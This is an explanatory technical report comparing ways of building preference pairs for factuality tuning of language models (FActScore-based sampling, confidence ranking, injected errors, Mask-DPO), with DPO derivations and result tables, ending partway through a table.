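# Sampled and Fact-Checked versus Deliberately Falsified Preference Pairs for Long-Form Factuality Tuning

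## What is long-form factuality tuning, and where do its preference pairs come from?

Long-form factuality tuning is extra training that reduces the share of false statements in a language model's long answers, such as biographies or explanations of a disease. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, described a method that later work uses as a baseline. They sampled several answers to the same prompt, used software instead of human labellers to estimate how much of each answer was true, and trained the model to give the truer answer in each pair a higher probability than the other.

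Pre-training a model to predict text does not reliably teach it to favour true statements. Tian and colleagues give the example of asking where the cellist Yo-Yo Ma was born. A model that always answers "idk, probably Paris?" is right, but whenever the training text words the answer differently, it is penalised more heavily than a model that spreads its probability over many phrasings and many places, including Antarctica. Preference pairs can train a model to favour true statements more directly. Each pair consists of two responses to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Marking them by factuality requires a way to measure how factual a long answer is.

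### Scoring an answer claim by claim

A model-written biography usually contains both true and false claims. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) counted an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in ChatGPT's biographies, and about 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported information. A single true-or-false verdict on the whole text would give zero to both a mostly right answer and a mostly wrong one. *FActScore* therefore scores atomic claims, which are short statements that each contain one fact.

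FActScore, the procedure they built, takes answers to prompts of the form "Tell me a bio of" some person and works in three steps:

1. **Extraction.** A language model goes through the answer sentence by sentence and lists the claims in each. One sentence about the performer Ylona Garcia, which named three television programmes, yielded eight claims, among them that she appeared in *ASAP* and that *ASAP* is a TV show.
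2. **Evidence retrieval.** For each claim, a search model picks five passages from the person's own page in English Wikipedia.
3. **Verdict.** Another language model reads the passages and the claim, followed by the question "True or False?". The claim counts as supported if "True" gets the higher probability.

The judging model can reach the wrong verdict even when it has evidence. It labeled the claim that Samuel Oboh is Nigerian "True", apparently because of his name, although Wikipedia describes him as a Canadian architect. To catch such errors, one variant of FActScore adds a second test, which hides each word of the claim in turn and uses Wikipedia text to estimate how likely that word is. A claim has to pass both tests.

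"Supported" means supported by Wikipedia, which is not quite the same as true. Min and colleagues checked 30 unsupported claims about little-known people and found support for three of them elsewhere on the web. Human annotators using the same definition gave ChatGPT a score of 58.3%. Its precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure, and in all the models they tested, claims late in an answer were unsupported more often than early ones.

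Biographies suit this procedure because almost every sentence in them states something a reader could look up. SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator (Wei et al., 2024), extends it to questions on 38 topics. It rewrites each claim to stand alone, filters out claims not worth checking, and looks up the rest with Google Search. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) is designed for answers that mix facts with advice, opinion or metaphor. It extracts only verifiable claims and checks each against up to ten search results. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du et al., 2026) still treats splitting, retrieving and verifying as the standard method, but faults the splitting step for producing needless fragments and changing what sentences mean.

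### Factual precision, error rate and F1@K

Let $T$ be the number of claims extracted from a response and $S$ the number that the evidence supports. In the notation of Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, factual precision $P$ and recall $R_K$ are

$$P=\frac{S}{T},\qquad R_K=\min\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right).$$

The error rate is $1-P$. A model's FActScore is its average precision over the prompts that it does not decline to answer. A model can raise that figure by writing less, or by declining the hard prompts, which is why SAFE and VeriScore also count recall. The number $K$ is a target: a response with at least $K$ supported claims has full recall. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two quantities,

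$$F_1@K=\frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K},$$

and equals zero when no claim has support.

Suppose $K$ is 30. An answer with 10 claims, 9 of them supported, has a precision of 0.90 but a recall of only 0.30, so its F1@30 is 0.45. An answer with 40 claims, 30 of them supported, has a precision of 0.75 and full recall, so its F1@30 is 0.86. The short answer would be the chosen one if the pair were ranked by precision, but F1@30 would favor the long one.

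F1@K depends heavily on the choice of $K$. In the SAFE results that *HalluLens* (2025) reports, GPT-4 Turbo scored 95.0 at $K=64$ and 66.4 at $K=178$. Claude 3 Haiku had the highest precision of all the models, 92.8%, but an F1@64 of only 73.5. There is also no agreed rule for setting $K$. Song and colleagues use the median number of claims extracted from all models' responses in a domain, *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the median number of supported claims, and *FactAlign* (2024) fixes $K$ at 100, so F1@K values from different papers are hard to compare.

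### What DPO does with a pair

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, is the training method that turns such pairs into a changed model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived it from the usual goal of reinforcement learning from human feedback: find a model whose responses earn a high reward $r(x,y)$ without drifting far from the model that training started with. That goal has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the starting model's probability for each response by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$ and then rescales, so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward gives

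$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x),$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor. $Z(x)$ is very costly to estimate, since it sums over every possible response. But the standard model of preferences, due to Bradley and Terry, depends only on the difference between two rewards, and in that difference $Z(x)$ cancels. What is left is a loss that needs no separate reward model:

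$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\rho(y_w)-\rho(y_l)]\big)\Big],\qquad \rho(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_w$ is the chosen response (winner) and $y_l$ is the rejected one (loser). $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model being trained, with parameters $\theta$, assigns to the whole response $y$. $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before training, so the log-ratio $\rho(y)$ measures how far training has raised or lowered the probability of $y$. The logistic function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number to between 0 and 1, and the positive constant $\beta$ sets how strongly training keeps the model close to the reference.

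Before the first step, the two models are identical, both log-ratios are zero, and the loss on every pair is $-\log 0.5$, or about 0.69. One training step on a pair raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one, and the change is larger when the model ranks the pair in the wrong order. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) reports this pattern for a single step on a single pair. Responses close in meaning to the chosen one also became more probable, while the probability of unrelated ones hardly changed.

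Over many steps and many pairs, the chosen response can lose probability, because the loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios. With $\beta=0.1$, the loss drops to about 0.13 if the log-probability of the chosen response rises by 5 and that of the rejected one falls by 15. It drops to the same value if the chosen response *falls* by 5 and the rejected one by 25. In an experiment in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) with 100 pairs and the small model GPT-2 Medium, the average log-probability of the chosen responses fell from −247 to −308 over 1,000 passes through the data, while that of the rejected responses fell from −259 to −437. This is called likelihood displacement, and it tends to persist. In one setting in *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026), 99.6% of the chosen responses that lost probability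 in the first pass kept losing it in each of the next three.

DPO trains on pairs of texts ranked by preference, and its loss has no term for factual accuracy. The ranking applies to each text as a whole, including its length, its tone and any errors that remain in the preferred response. What the model learns about accuracy therefore depends on how the two texts differ, which depends on how they were produced.

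### On-policy and off-policy text

It also depends on whether the model would have written those texts itself. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models via DPO* (Yang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) calls a response on-policy if the reference model gives it a probability above some small threshold, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)>\epsilon$, and off-policy if its probability is low or close to zero. (In that paper, $x$ comes with an image.) *P$^2$-DPO* (2026) uses the same definition. Any particular text of a few hundred words has a tiny probability, even one the model has just produced, so it is more useful to compare a response's probability with that of the model's own typical responses of similar length.

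Other writers define "on-policy" and "off-policy" differently. *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reserves "on-policy" for pairs generated by the model in training or a recent version of it. Amatya and colleagues call DPO on any fixed set of pairs off-policy, even when the model wrote every response, because the model changes during training and the responses do not. In the rest of this report, text is on-policy if the model would produce it with appreciable probability and off-policy if the model would hardly ever produce it.

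### Four ways to make a pair

Take an invented botanist, Elena Marsh, who was born in Leeds in 1902, studied at Manchester and published a moss atlas in 1938. She never taught. Asked for her biography, the model produces two samples:

- Sample A: "Elena Marsh was a botanist, born in Leeds in 1902. She published a moss atlas in 1941."
- Sample B: "Elena Marsh was a botanist, born in York in 1902. She studied at Oxford and taught in Vienna."

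Each sample contains five claims. Sample A has one error, the year of the atlas, and sample B has three. The table shows a pair that each source might yield.

| Source of the pair | Chosen response | Rejected response |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled and verified | Sample A | Sample B |
| Confidence-ranked | Sample B | Sample A |
| Injected error | "Elena Marsh was a botanist, born in Leeds in 1902. She studied at Manchester and published a moss atlas in 1938." | "Elena Marsh was a botanist, born in Cardiff in 1902. She studied at Manchester and published a moss atlas in 1956." |
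| Corrected | "Elena Marsh was a botanist, born in Leeds in 1902. She published a moss atlas in 1938." | Sample A |

In a sampled-and-verified pair, a check against outside evidence determines which response is preferred. Sample A has a precision of 0.8 and sample B has 0.4, so sample A becomes the chosen response even though it contains a wrong year. Tian and colleagues made such pairs with FActScore. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) uses a stricter selection rule, keeping the two samples with the widest gap in precision among those whose lengths differ by no more than about a tenth.

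A confidence-ranked pair is ordered by the model's own consistency instead of by evidence. Tian and colleagues turned each claim into a question, sampled 20 answers to it, and used the share of the most common answer as the claim's score. Both samples about Marsh lead to the same questions about her profession, birthplace and year of birth, so those scores are equal and the remaining claims decide the order. Suppose the model answers "Oxford" 17 times out of 20 and "Vienna" 15 times, and names the moss atlas 16 times, but gives no single year for it more than 6 times. Sample B then ranks higher, although it contains more errors. If the answers about Oxford and Vienna had varied widely instead, the ranking would have matched the fact-checker's.

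An injected-error pair is made by deliberately adding false details to a good response. Lyu, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *KnowTuning*, split a reference answer into atomic claims, had an OpenAI model turn them into false ones, and combined these into the rejected response. They reworded the original answer for the chosen response. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, prompted a language model to write plausible false claims into correct responses. The errors are known in advance, so no fact-checker has to find them. But the model being trained may never have been inclined to make those errors, such as placing Marsh's birth in Cardiff.

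A corrected pair instead uses the model's own text as the rejected response and the same text with its errors fixed as the chosen one, so the only difference between the two responses about Marsh is a year. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) describes a general version of this method, in which GPT-4 Turbo made minimal revisions to the output of a smaller model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct. GPT-4 Turbo was instructed to improve clarity and engagement as well as correctness, so the responses in those pairs do not differ only in their factual errors.

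The sources can be combined. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes two kinds of rejected responses in the image-related training of Meta's Llama 3 models. Some contained subtle errors that a language model had inserted, and others were Llama 3's own discarded samples, which were added, according to the paper, because they are more on-policy.

The question is which of these sources lowers the error rate of long answers more, and why. Comparing sampled-and-verified pairs with injected-error pairs cannot by itself explain why, because both the rejected and the chosen texts come from different places. Sampled pairs penalise errors that the model made, while injected-error pairs penalise errors that someone else invented. The chosen text in a sampled pair is also the model's own writing, including its mistakes, whereas in an injected-error pair it is often a cleaner text by a person or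 a stronger model. If one trained model makes fewer errors than the other, either difference could be the cause.

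## How are pairs built by sampling responses and checking their claims?

The basic method for building sampled and fact-checked pairs is FactTune-FS, which Tian and colleagues named after FActScore. A related method, FactTune-MC, ranks samples by the model's own confidence. FactTune-FS starts with a list of subjects that have Wikipedia pages and a prompt about each, such as "Write a short biography of Mary Wollstonecraft."

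### The FactTune-FS recipe

For biographies, the recipe has four steps:

1. **Sampling.** The model writes ten answers to each prompt at temperature 1.0, which means that it draws each next word with exactly the probability it assigns to that word.
2. **Scoring.** FActScore measures the factual precision of each answer. GPT-3.5 lists the claims, and a version of Llama-1-7B fine-tuned for fact-checking compares them with the subject's Wikipedia article.
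3. **Pairing.** Every answer meets every other answer to the same prompt. The one with the higher score becomes the chosen response, and pairs with equal scores drop out.
4. **Training.** The model first learns to imitate all the samples, good and bad. This step is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. DPO then starts from the resulting model, which also serves as the reference model.

Sampling $n$ answers to each of $m$ prompts yields $m\,n(n-1)/2-k$ pairs, where $k$ is the number of ties. Ten answers make 45 pairs, so the 296 people in the preprint's training set give 13,320 pairs before ties are removed. For the second task, questions about diseases, Tian and colleagues used 150 conditions with six questions each and six answers per question, which gives 13,500 pairs before ties are removed.

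If there are no ties, each of ten biographies appears in nine pairs. The best is the chosen response in all nine, and the worst is the rejected response in all nine. The fifth best is chosen five times and rejected four times, which cancels out much of the training pressure on it.

Tian and colleagues trained both Llama-1 and Llama-2 but sampled all the answers from Llama-1. This matters for the comparison with injected errors because Llama-2 was trained on Llama-1's mistakes rather than its own, although the SFT step should have made similar text probable for Llama-2 before DPO began.

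### Results on biographies and medical questions

The paper has two versions, with different data and figures. The November 2023 preprint tested the models on 59 people. The version Tian and colleagues published at ICLR 2024 used 288 people for training and 125 for testing, and the table gives its results. "Before" is the model after SFT but before DPO, and the claim counts are averages per answer.

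| Model and task | Correct / incorrect claims before | Precision before | Correct / incorrect claims after | Precision after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 7B, biographies | 13.54 / 6.54 | 69.6% | 14.51 / 3.74 | 81.2% |
| Llama-2 7B, biographies | 13.47 / 6.49 | 68.7% | 19.32 / 2.76 | 88.0% |
| Llama-1 7B, medical | 9.96 / 6.86 | 60.0% | 12.60 / 4.18 | 74.6% |
| Llama-2 7B, medical | 10.68 / 6.22 | 62.7% | 13.29 / 2.97 | 80.9% |

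In all four rows, the models made more correct claims and fewer incorrect ones, so they did not gain precision merely by writing less. Llama-2's error rate on biographies dropped from 31.3% to 12.0%.

The measured gain depends heavily on the baseline. In the preprint, Llama-1's precision on biographies rose from 56.8% to 81.2%, a gain of 24 points, compared with 12 in the published paper. The tuned model's precision was the same in both versions, and only the score before DPO differed. Llama-2-Chat, Meta's own chat version of Llama-2, had a precision of 77.4% on biographies and made more correct claims (21.41) than the FactTune-FS model. The published abstract reports a 53% reduction in error rate relative to Llama-2-Chat on biographies, but the paper's precision figures give 47%. For medical questions, both give 50%.

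Tian and colleagues also applied the method to Llama-2-Chat. Precision on biographies rose from 77.4% to 82.1%. Incorrect claims fell from 6.30 to 4.38 per answer, but correct claims also fell, from 21.41 to 20.02. Training on pairs from one task also helped a little on the other. Medical pairs raised biography precision from 77.4% to 79.6%, and biography pairs raised medical precision from 61.9% to 63.5%.

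FActScore both labelled the training pairs and graded the finished models, so a model could in principle have learned to score higher without becoming more accurate. To test this, Tian and colleagues hired people through the website Prolific, gave them the relevant Wikipedia article, and asked them to count the facts and the errors in 25 answers from each Llama-1 model.

| Task | Human rating before → after | FActScore before → after |
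|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 58.2% → 84.6% | 66.9% → 92.1% |
| Medical questions | 66.2% → 83.8% | 53.4% → 80.6% |

The human raters confirmed a large gain on both tasks. They found a gain of 26 points on biographies, close to FActScore's 25, but only 18 points on medical questions, compared with FActScore's 27. These figures are rough because there were only 25 answers per model.

Tuning changed fluency as well as accuracy. GPT-4 compared 100 answers from the FactTune-FS model with answers from the SFT model and judged the FactTune-FS answer more fluent only 33% of the time. The results are also limited to 7-billion-parameter models from 2023 writing about well-known people and common diseases.

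### FLAME: adding factuality pairs to general training

An assistant also has to write stories and solve equations, and the share of supported claims is a poor measure of a story's quality. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) therefore added fact-checked pairs to the general training of an assistant, starting from Llama-2 70B.

Their pipeline first sorts the prompts by asking the model itself whether each one needs factual knowledge from Wikipedia. "Please give me a brief history of coffee" counts as fact-seeking, while "Tell me a story about a pig who goes to the moon" does not. The sorting is loose, since the model also classified a request to solve a cubic equation as fact-seeking.

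The SFT stage uses 3,200 prompts with answers written by people. For the 1,013 fact-seeking prompts, Lin and colleagues replaced the human answers with ten samples from the pre-trained model. They did this because human answers can contain facts the model does not know, and a pilot study had suggested that training on such text leads to more errors.

For the DPO stage, the model answers 20,000 further prompts four times each, and every answer to a fact-seeking prompt receives two scores:

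- **Helpfulness**, on a scale from 1 to 5. The SFT model acts as the judge, and the score is the average of three judgements.
- **Factuality**, the share of atomic claims that a 7-billion-parameter Llama model considers true after reading ten passages retrieved from Wikipedia.

Lin and colleagues used the answer with the highest factuality score as the chosen response and the one with the lowest as the rejected response. They discarded pairs whose helpfulness scores differed by more than 0.5, so that DPO would not also learn from large differences in helpfulness. This left 4,211 factuality pairs, which they mixed evenly in training with 18,603 pairs ranked by helpfulness alone.

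They trained models with and without each change, so we can see what the pairs contributed. In the table, Alpaca Fact is a set of 241 fact-seeking questions on mixed topics.

| SFT answers to fact-seeking prompts | DPO pairs | Biography precision | Correct / incorrect claims per biography | Alpaca Fact precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Helpfulness only | 42.3% | 24.6 / 35.0 | 41.6% |
| Human | Helpfulness and factuality | 44.9% | 23.7 / 30.3 | 45.0% |
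| Model's own | Helpfulness only | 46.3% | 24.0 / 28.7 | 43.9% |
| Model's own | Helpfulness and factuality (FLAME) | 47.9% | 25.9 / 28.5 | 48.7% |

Most of FLAME's 5.6-point gain on biographies thus comes from the change to SFT, which accounts for 3.0 to 4.0 points. The preference pairs account for the other 1.6 to 2.6. On Alpaca Fact, the pairs add more, 3.4 to 4.8 points. All these gains are far smaller than those of FactTune-FS, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. FLAME's test biographies include obscure people, and at any point in training, at least half of its examples taught helpfulness.

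Training only on factuality pairs made the assistant less helpful. It won 40.8% of comparisons with the standard model on 805 general instructions, as judged by a version of GPT-4. FLAME won 51.2%, although Amatya and colleagues could not reproduce that result. When Lin and colleagues made factuality pairs from all prompts without sorting them, biography precision rose by almost two points, but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%.

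Using more pairs barely changed biography precision. Pairing only the best and worst of the four answers gave 3,315 pairs and a precision of 44.9%. Forming all possible pairs, as FactTune-FS does, but dropping those whose scores differed by less than 0.2, gave 5,126 pairs and a precision of 45.0%.

### Mask-DPO: leaving out misleading sentences

FactTune-FS and FLAME rank whole responses, so DPO also rewards the errors in a chosen response and penalises the true statements in a rejected one. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) designed *Mask-DPO* to remove these misleading signals.

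Their method rests on a simple property of the DPO loss. A language model writes from left to right, so the probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its sentences, each given the prompt and the sentences before it. The log-ratio $\rho(y)$ of an answer $y$ is therefore a sum over its sentences $s_1,\dots,s_N$:

$$\rho(y)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\rho(s_i),\qquad \rho(s_i)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(s_i\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_i\mid x,s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})}.$$

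Suppose a checker gives each sentence a label $a_i$, which is 0 if the sentence is free of errors and 1 if it is not. Mask-DPO then keeps only the correct sentences of the chosen response $y_w$ and the incorrect sentences of the rejected response $y_l$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Mask-DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\sum_{s_i\in y_w,\;a_i=0}\rho(s_i)\;-\sum_{s_j\in y_l,\;a_j=1}\rho(s_j)\Big]\Big)\Big].$$

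In the example of the invented botanist Elena Marsh, the chosen response was "Elena Marsh was a botanist, born in Leeds in 1902. She published a moss atlas in 1941." Ordinary DPO would also make the second sentence more probable, although the year is wrong. Mask-DPO leaves that sentence out of the loss. The rejected response began "Elena Marsh was a botanist, born in York in 1902." The birthplace is wrong, so the whole sentence stays in the loss, and training also makes the true statements that Marsh was a botanist and was born in 1902 less probable. Gu and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and write that the method could use labels for single phrases, but no available checker supplied them. A masked sentence also stays in the context for later sentences, so the model still learns to continue from an error.

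Gu and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to sample 32 answers to each of 8,046 questions. ANAH-v2, a model trained to annotate errors, labelled every sentence as containing no facts, being correct, contradicting the reference text, or being unverifiable. The first two labels count as correct, so a polite closing line raises an answer's score. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each question form a pair. Gu and colleagues discarded pairs in which the chosen response contained nothing correct or the rejected response had no errors.

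They compared the result with their own run of FactTune on the same base model. The in-domain test has 177 questions similar to the training questions but on other topics. The biographies are out of domain because the training questions included no biography tasks.

| Model | In-domain, graded by ANAH-v2 | In-domain, graded by FActScore | Biographies, graded by FActScore | Correct / incorrect claims per biography |
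|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 49.2% | 19.4% | 30.3% | 16.83 / 31.57 |
| FactTune | 56.8% | 22.7% | 38.0% | 15.93 / 23.97 |
| DPO on ANAH-v2 pairs, no mask | 68.4% | 23.4% | not reported | not reported |
| Mask-DPO | 77.5% | 25.6% | 39.4% | 12.16 / 15.24 |

Mask-DPO leads FactTune by almost 21 points when ANAH-v2 grades the answers. But ANAH-v2 also labelled the training pairs for Mask-DPO, while FactTune used FActScore labels. When FActScore grades the same in-domain answers, the lead is 2.9 points. On biographies, the lead is 1.4 points, but Mask-DPO gave fewer correct claims than either FactTune or the untrained model, so shorter answers may explain some of its precision.

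The run without the mask separates the effect of the mask from the effect of changing the source of labels. The mask adds 9.1 points by ANAH-v2's grading and 2.1 by FActScore's. Labelling with ANAH-v2 instead of FActScore, which Gu and colleagues consider the main difference between the first two trained models in the table, adds 11.6 points by ANAH-v2's grading but only 0.8 by FActScore's. The mask therefore helps by either measure, but most of the benefit of the new labels appears only when ANAH-v2 supplies both the labels and the grades.

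Gu and colleagues also varied the prompts and the sampling. Training on one question for each of 2,682 topics gave a score of 69.0%, while the same number of questions spread over 894 topics, three per topic, gave 65.0%. Sampling temperature had a larger effect. Pairs sampled at a temperature of 0.25 gave 65.3%, against 77.5% at 0.8 and 74.2% at 1.0, because answers sampled at low temperature resemble each other and leave fewer differences to rank.

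Sampling also shows that the untrained model could already write much more accurate answers than it usually did. A single answer scored 47.8% on average, but when ANAH-v2 picked the best of 16, the average was 73.4%. After Mask-DPO, a single answer reached 70.7%, so training made accurate answers more common. Gu and colleagues argue that training did more than this, since the trained model still led by 13 points when both models had 256 attempts. ANAH-v2 was the judge in that comparison too.

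### Where the recipe breaks

**The checker makes mistakes.** Lin and colleagues ranked a set of answers by number of errors, once using their factuality checker and once using human annotations. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.34, where 1 means identical orders and 0 means unrelated ones. If there are no ties, the checker and the humans ordered about two-thirds of the pairs of answers the same way. This was the best checker they tried. Checking whole sentences instead of atomic claims lowered the correlation to 0.25. Skipping sentences that seemed to contain no facts made the trained model less accurate, probably because the filter also made mistakes.

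The mistakes are lopsided. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims that VeriScore had already judged. Where the two agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. In a set with equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims, this would mean that the checker accepts about 73% of the claims that the evidence supports and 4% of the others. Write $t$ and $f$ for these two rates, and $p$ for the true share of supported claims in an answer. The score it can expect is then

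$$q=f+(t-f)\,p.$$

With $t=0.73$ and $f=0.04$, the expected gap between two answers shrinks to 69% of its true size, but the better answer still scores higher on average. The labels on individual pairs are less reliable. Suppose two answers have 20 claims each, with 16 supported in one and 15 in the other, and the checker's mistakes are independent. The checker would reverse the pair about 32% of the time and score a tie another 15%. If the second answer had only 8 supported claims, the checker would reverse the pair less than 1% of the time. This is a reason to pair the best sample with the worst, as FLAME and Mask-DPO do. Forming all pairs, as FactTune-FS does, adds many close ones whose labels are little better than chance.

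**Evidence is missing.** If the search finds no evidence for a true claim, the claim gets the same label as a false one. Amatya and colleagues checked biography claims against both web search results and the person's Wikipedia article. The article supported only two fifths of the claims that the web supported, and precision fell by about twenty points. An answer with an obscure but true detail loses to one that repeats what the article contains, and a model trained on enough of these pairs can learn to leave such details out. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs good reference texts, which specialised fields may lack.

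**Checking claims takes money and computation.** Tian and colleagues cite a cost of about $2,000 for having people annotate 505 biographies, with a professional spending nine minutes on each. At that rate, the 2,960 training biographies in their preprint would have cost almost $12,000 and taken 444 hours. Software is cheaper, but it still had to check about 60,000 claims if each biography contained about 20. Taking extremes from a larger pool requires more labelling per pair. Gu and colleagues labelled more than 257,000 answers to get at most 8,046 pairs.

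**Both responses can be wrong.** The ranking is relative, so an answer with two supported claims out of ten is chosen if its rival has only one. DPO then raises the probability of an answer that is 80% false. This is normal for subjects the model knows poorly. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's test biographies contained almost twice as many incorrect claims as correct ones, so even an answer well above its average can be mostly wrong. FactTune-FS sets no minimum score for a chosen response. Mask-DPO requires at least one correct sentence and does not reward the incorrect ones. Neither method can teach the model a fact that appears in none of its samples, so the model won't learn that Marsh studied at Manchester if it never writes that she did.

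## Can the model's own confidence replace the fact-checker?

Tian and colleagues designed FactTune-MC to work without reference texts. It relies on the model being well calibrated, which means, for example, that about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Ranking by confidence achieved most of fact-checking's gain on biographies, but much less of it on medical questions. It also can't distinguish an error the model always repeats from a correct answer it always repeats.

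### From claims to a confidence score

GPT-3.5 splits the response into atomic claims, as in FactTune-FS, and then turns each claim into a question. The wording has to rule out answers of the wrong kind. For example, "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello" should become "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" If the question were "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?", a model might answer "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, and its confidence score would be low because the question was ambiguous, even if it had no doubt about the instrument.

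The share of the most common of the model's 20 answers is the claim's score, as in the earlier example of the invented botanist Elena Marsh. Software first groups equivalent answers, and the response's score is the average over its claims. Here are two claims about Marsh, who was born in Leeds and published her moss atlas in 1938:

| Claim in the response | Question | 20 answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
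| She was born in Leeds. | In which city was the botanist Elena Marsh born? | Leeds 18, York 1, Bradford 1 | 0.90 |
| She published a moss atlas in 1941. | In which year did the botanist Elena Marsh publish her moss atlas? | 1938 six times, 1941 five, 1935 four, five other years once each | 0.30 |

A response with only these two claims scores 0.60.

*Atomic Consistency Preference Optimization for Long-Form Question Answering* (Chen, Thirukovalluru and colleagues, 2025) points out that the score ignores what the response claimed. The year 1941 scores 0.30 because of answers that say 1938. If a response said that Marsh was born in York, that claim would score 0.90, because the model nearly always answers "Leeds". Counting only the answers that agree with the claim would give it 0.05. FactTune-MC therefore favours responses about questions the model answers consistently, even when the response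 contradicts the model's usual answer.

The method still requires a lot of computation even though it doesn't use evidence. The roughly 60,000 claims in the preprint's training biographies would need 1.2 million short answers, in addition to the work GPT-3.5 does. Chen and colleagues left FactTune out of their experiments partly because it would have required two million calls to GPT-3.5 for their training set of 2,097 prompts.

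### Results beside the fact-checked version

The November 2023 preprint compares the two rankings directly. Its figures differ from the published version's figures given earlier. Each cell shows precision, with the numbers of correct and incorrect claims per answer in brackets.

| Model and task | After SFT | FactTune-MC | FactTune-FS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-1 7B, biographies | 56.8% (13.78 / 12.16) | 78.3% (10.59 / 2.94) | 81.2% (14.81 / 3.75) |
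| Llama-2 7B, biographies | 70.1% (12.19 / 5.19) | 84.6% (11.31 / 2.06) | 89.5% (17.06 / 2.00) |
| Llama-1 7B, medical | 63.0% (10.75 / 6.31) | 64.2% (12.31 / 6.88) | 70.7% (10.88 / 4.50) |
| Llama-2 7B, medical | 63.5% (11.75 / 6.75) | 70.4% (11.41 / 4.80) | 78.3% (12.53 / 3.47) |

On Llama-2's biographies, confidence ranking achieved three quarters of the gain in precision from fact-checking. The two tuned models made almost the same number of errors per biography, 2.06 with confidence ranking and 2.00 with fact-checking. Their precision differs because the number of correct claims rose to 17 with fact-checked pairs but fell slightly, to 11, with confidence-ranked pairs. On medical questions, confidence ranking achieved less than half of the fact-checked gain for Llama-2 and about a sixth for Llama-1.

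Tian and colleagues took the repeated answers from Llama-1 in all their experiments, so only Llama-1 learned from its own confidence, while Llama-2 learned from the older model's. The gap between the two rankings was smaller on Llama-2-Chat, where confidence ranking raised precision on biographies from 74.8% to 81.2% and fact-checking raised it to 83.1%.

### Which parts of the recipe matter

Tian and colleagues varied three parts of the scoring, using 12 answers per question instead of 20. The cheapest variant skips the questions. It resamples the named entities in a biography, or the noun phrases in a medical answer, and needs no GPT-3.5. Another variant replaces the largest share with the entropy of the groups,

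$$H=-\sum_j p_j\log p_j,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of answers in group $j$, and low entropy means high confidence. If half the answers say Leeds, the largest share is 0.5 whether the other half all say York or name ten different cities. The entropy is 0.69 in the first case and 1.84 in the second. The last comparison is between two ways of grouping answers: GPT-3.5 can decide which ones are equivalent, or a simple string match can check whether they contain the same words, leaving out words like "the" and "in".

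| What is resampled | Grouping | Largest share: biographies / medical | Entropy: biographies / medical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Named entities or noun phrases | String match | 69.3% / 67.3% | 69.3% / 66.0% |
| Answers to questions | String match | 84.0% / 67.3% | 81.0% / 71.1% |
| Answers to questions | GPT-3.5 | 79.4% / 66.8% | 77.8% / 66.1% |

Only the questions made a large difference, about 12 to 15 points on biographies with string matching. The largest share scored three points higher than entropy on biographies but almost four points lower on medical questions. The test sets covered 59 people and 50 medical conditions, so such gaps are weak evidence. String matching did better than GPT-3.5, which surprised Tian and colleagues. They suspect that string matching always errs in the same direction, which leaves the ranking mostly intact, while GPT-3.5 errs in both directions and so adds noise.

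### Asking the model to judge the claim

In *Self-Alignment for Factuality*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2024) instead show the model a question and the answer implied by the claim, ask whether that answer is true or false, and use the probability of "True" as the claim's score. This score, called P(True), depends on the claim itself, so a response that says Marsh was born in York can lose points for that claim.

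The unmodified model was overconfident as a judge. Zhang and colleagues measured its AUROC, which is how often it scored a correct answer above a wrong one. Guessing gives 50%. Llama-2 7B reached 79.8% on common-sense questions but only 52.8% on medical exam questions. They then trained the judge on its own sampled answers to about 82,000 questions, labelling each answer by comparing it with a known correct one. This raised the two figures to 84.7% and 60.4%. The trained judge needs no fact-checker for biographies, but training it still requires outside labels.

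The next table shows the effect on biographies, with correct and incorrect claims again in brackets.

| Source of the ranking | Llama-1 7B | Llama-2 7B |
|---|---|---|
| No tuning | 30.7% (7.7 / 16.9) | 40.5% (8.8 / 12.7) |
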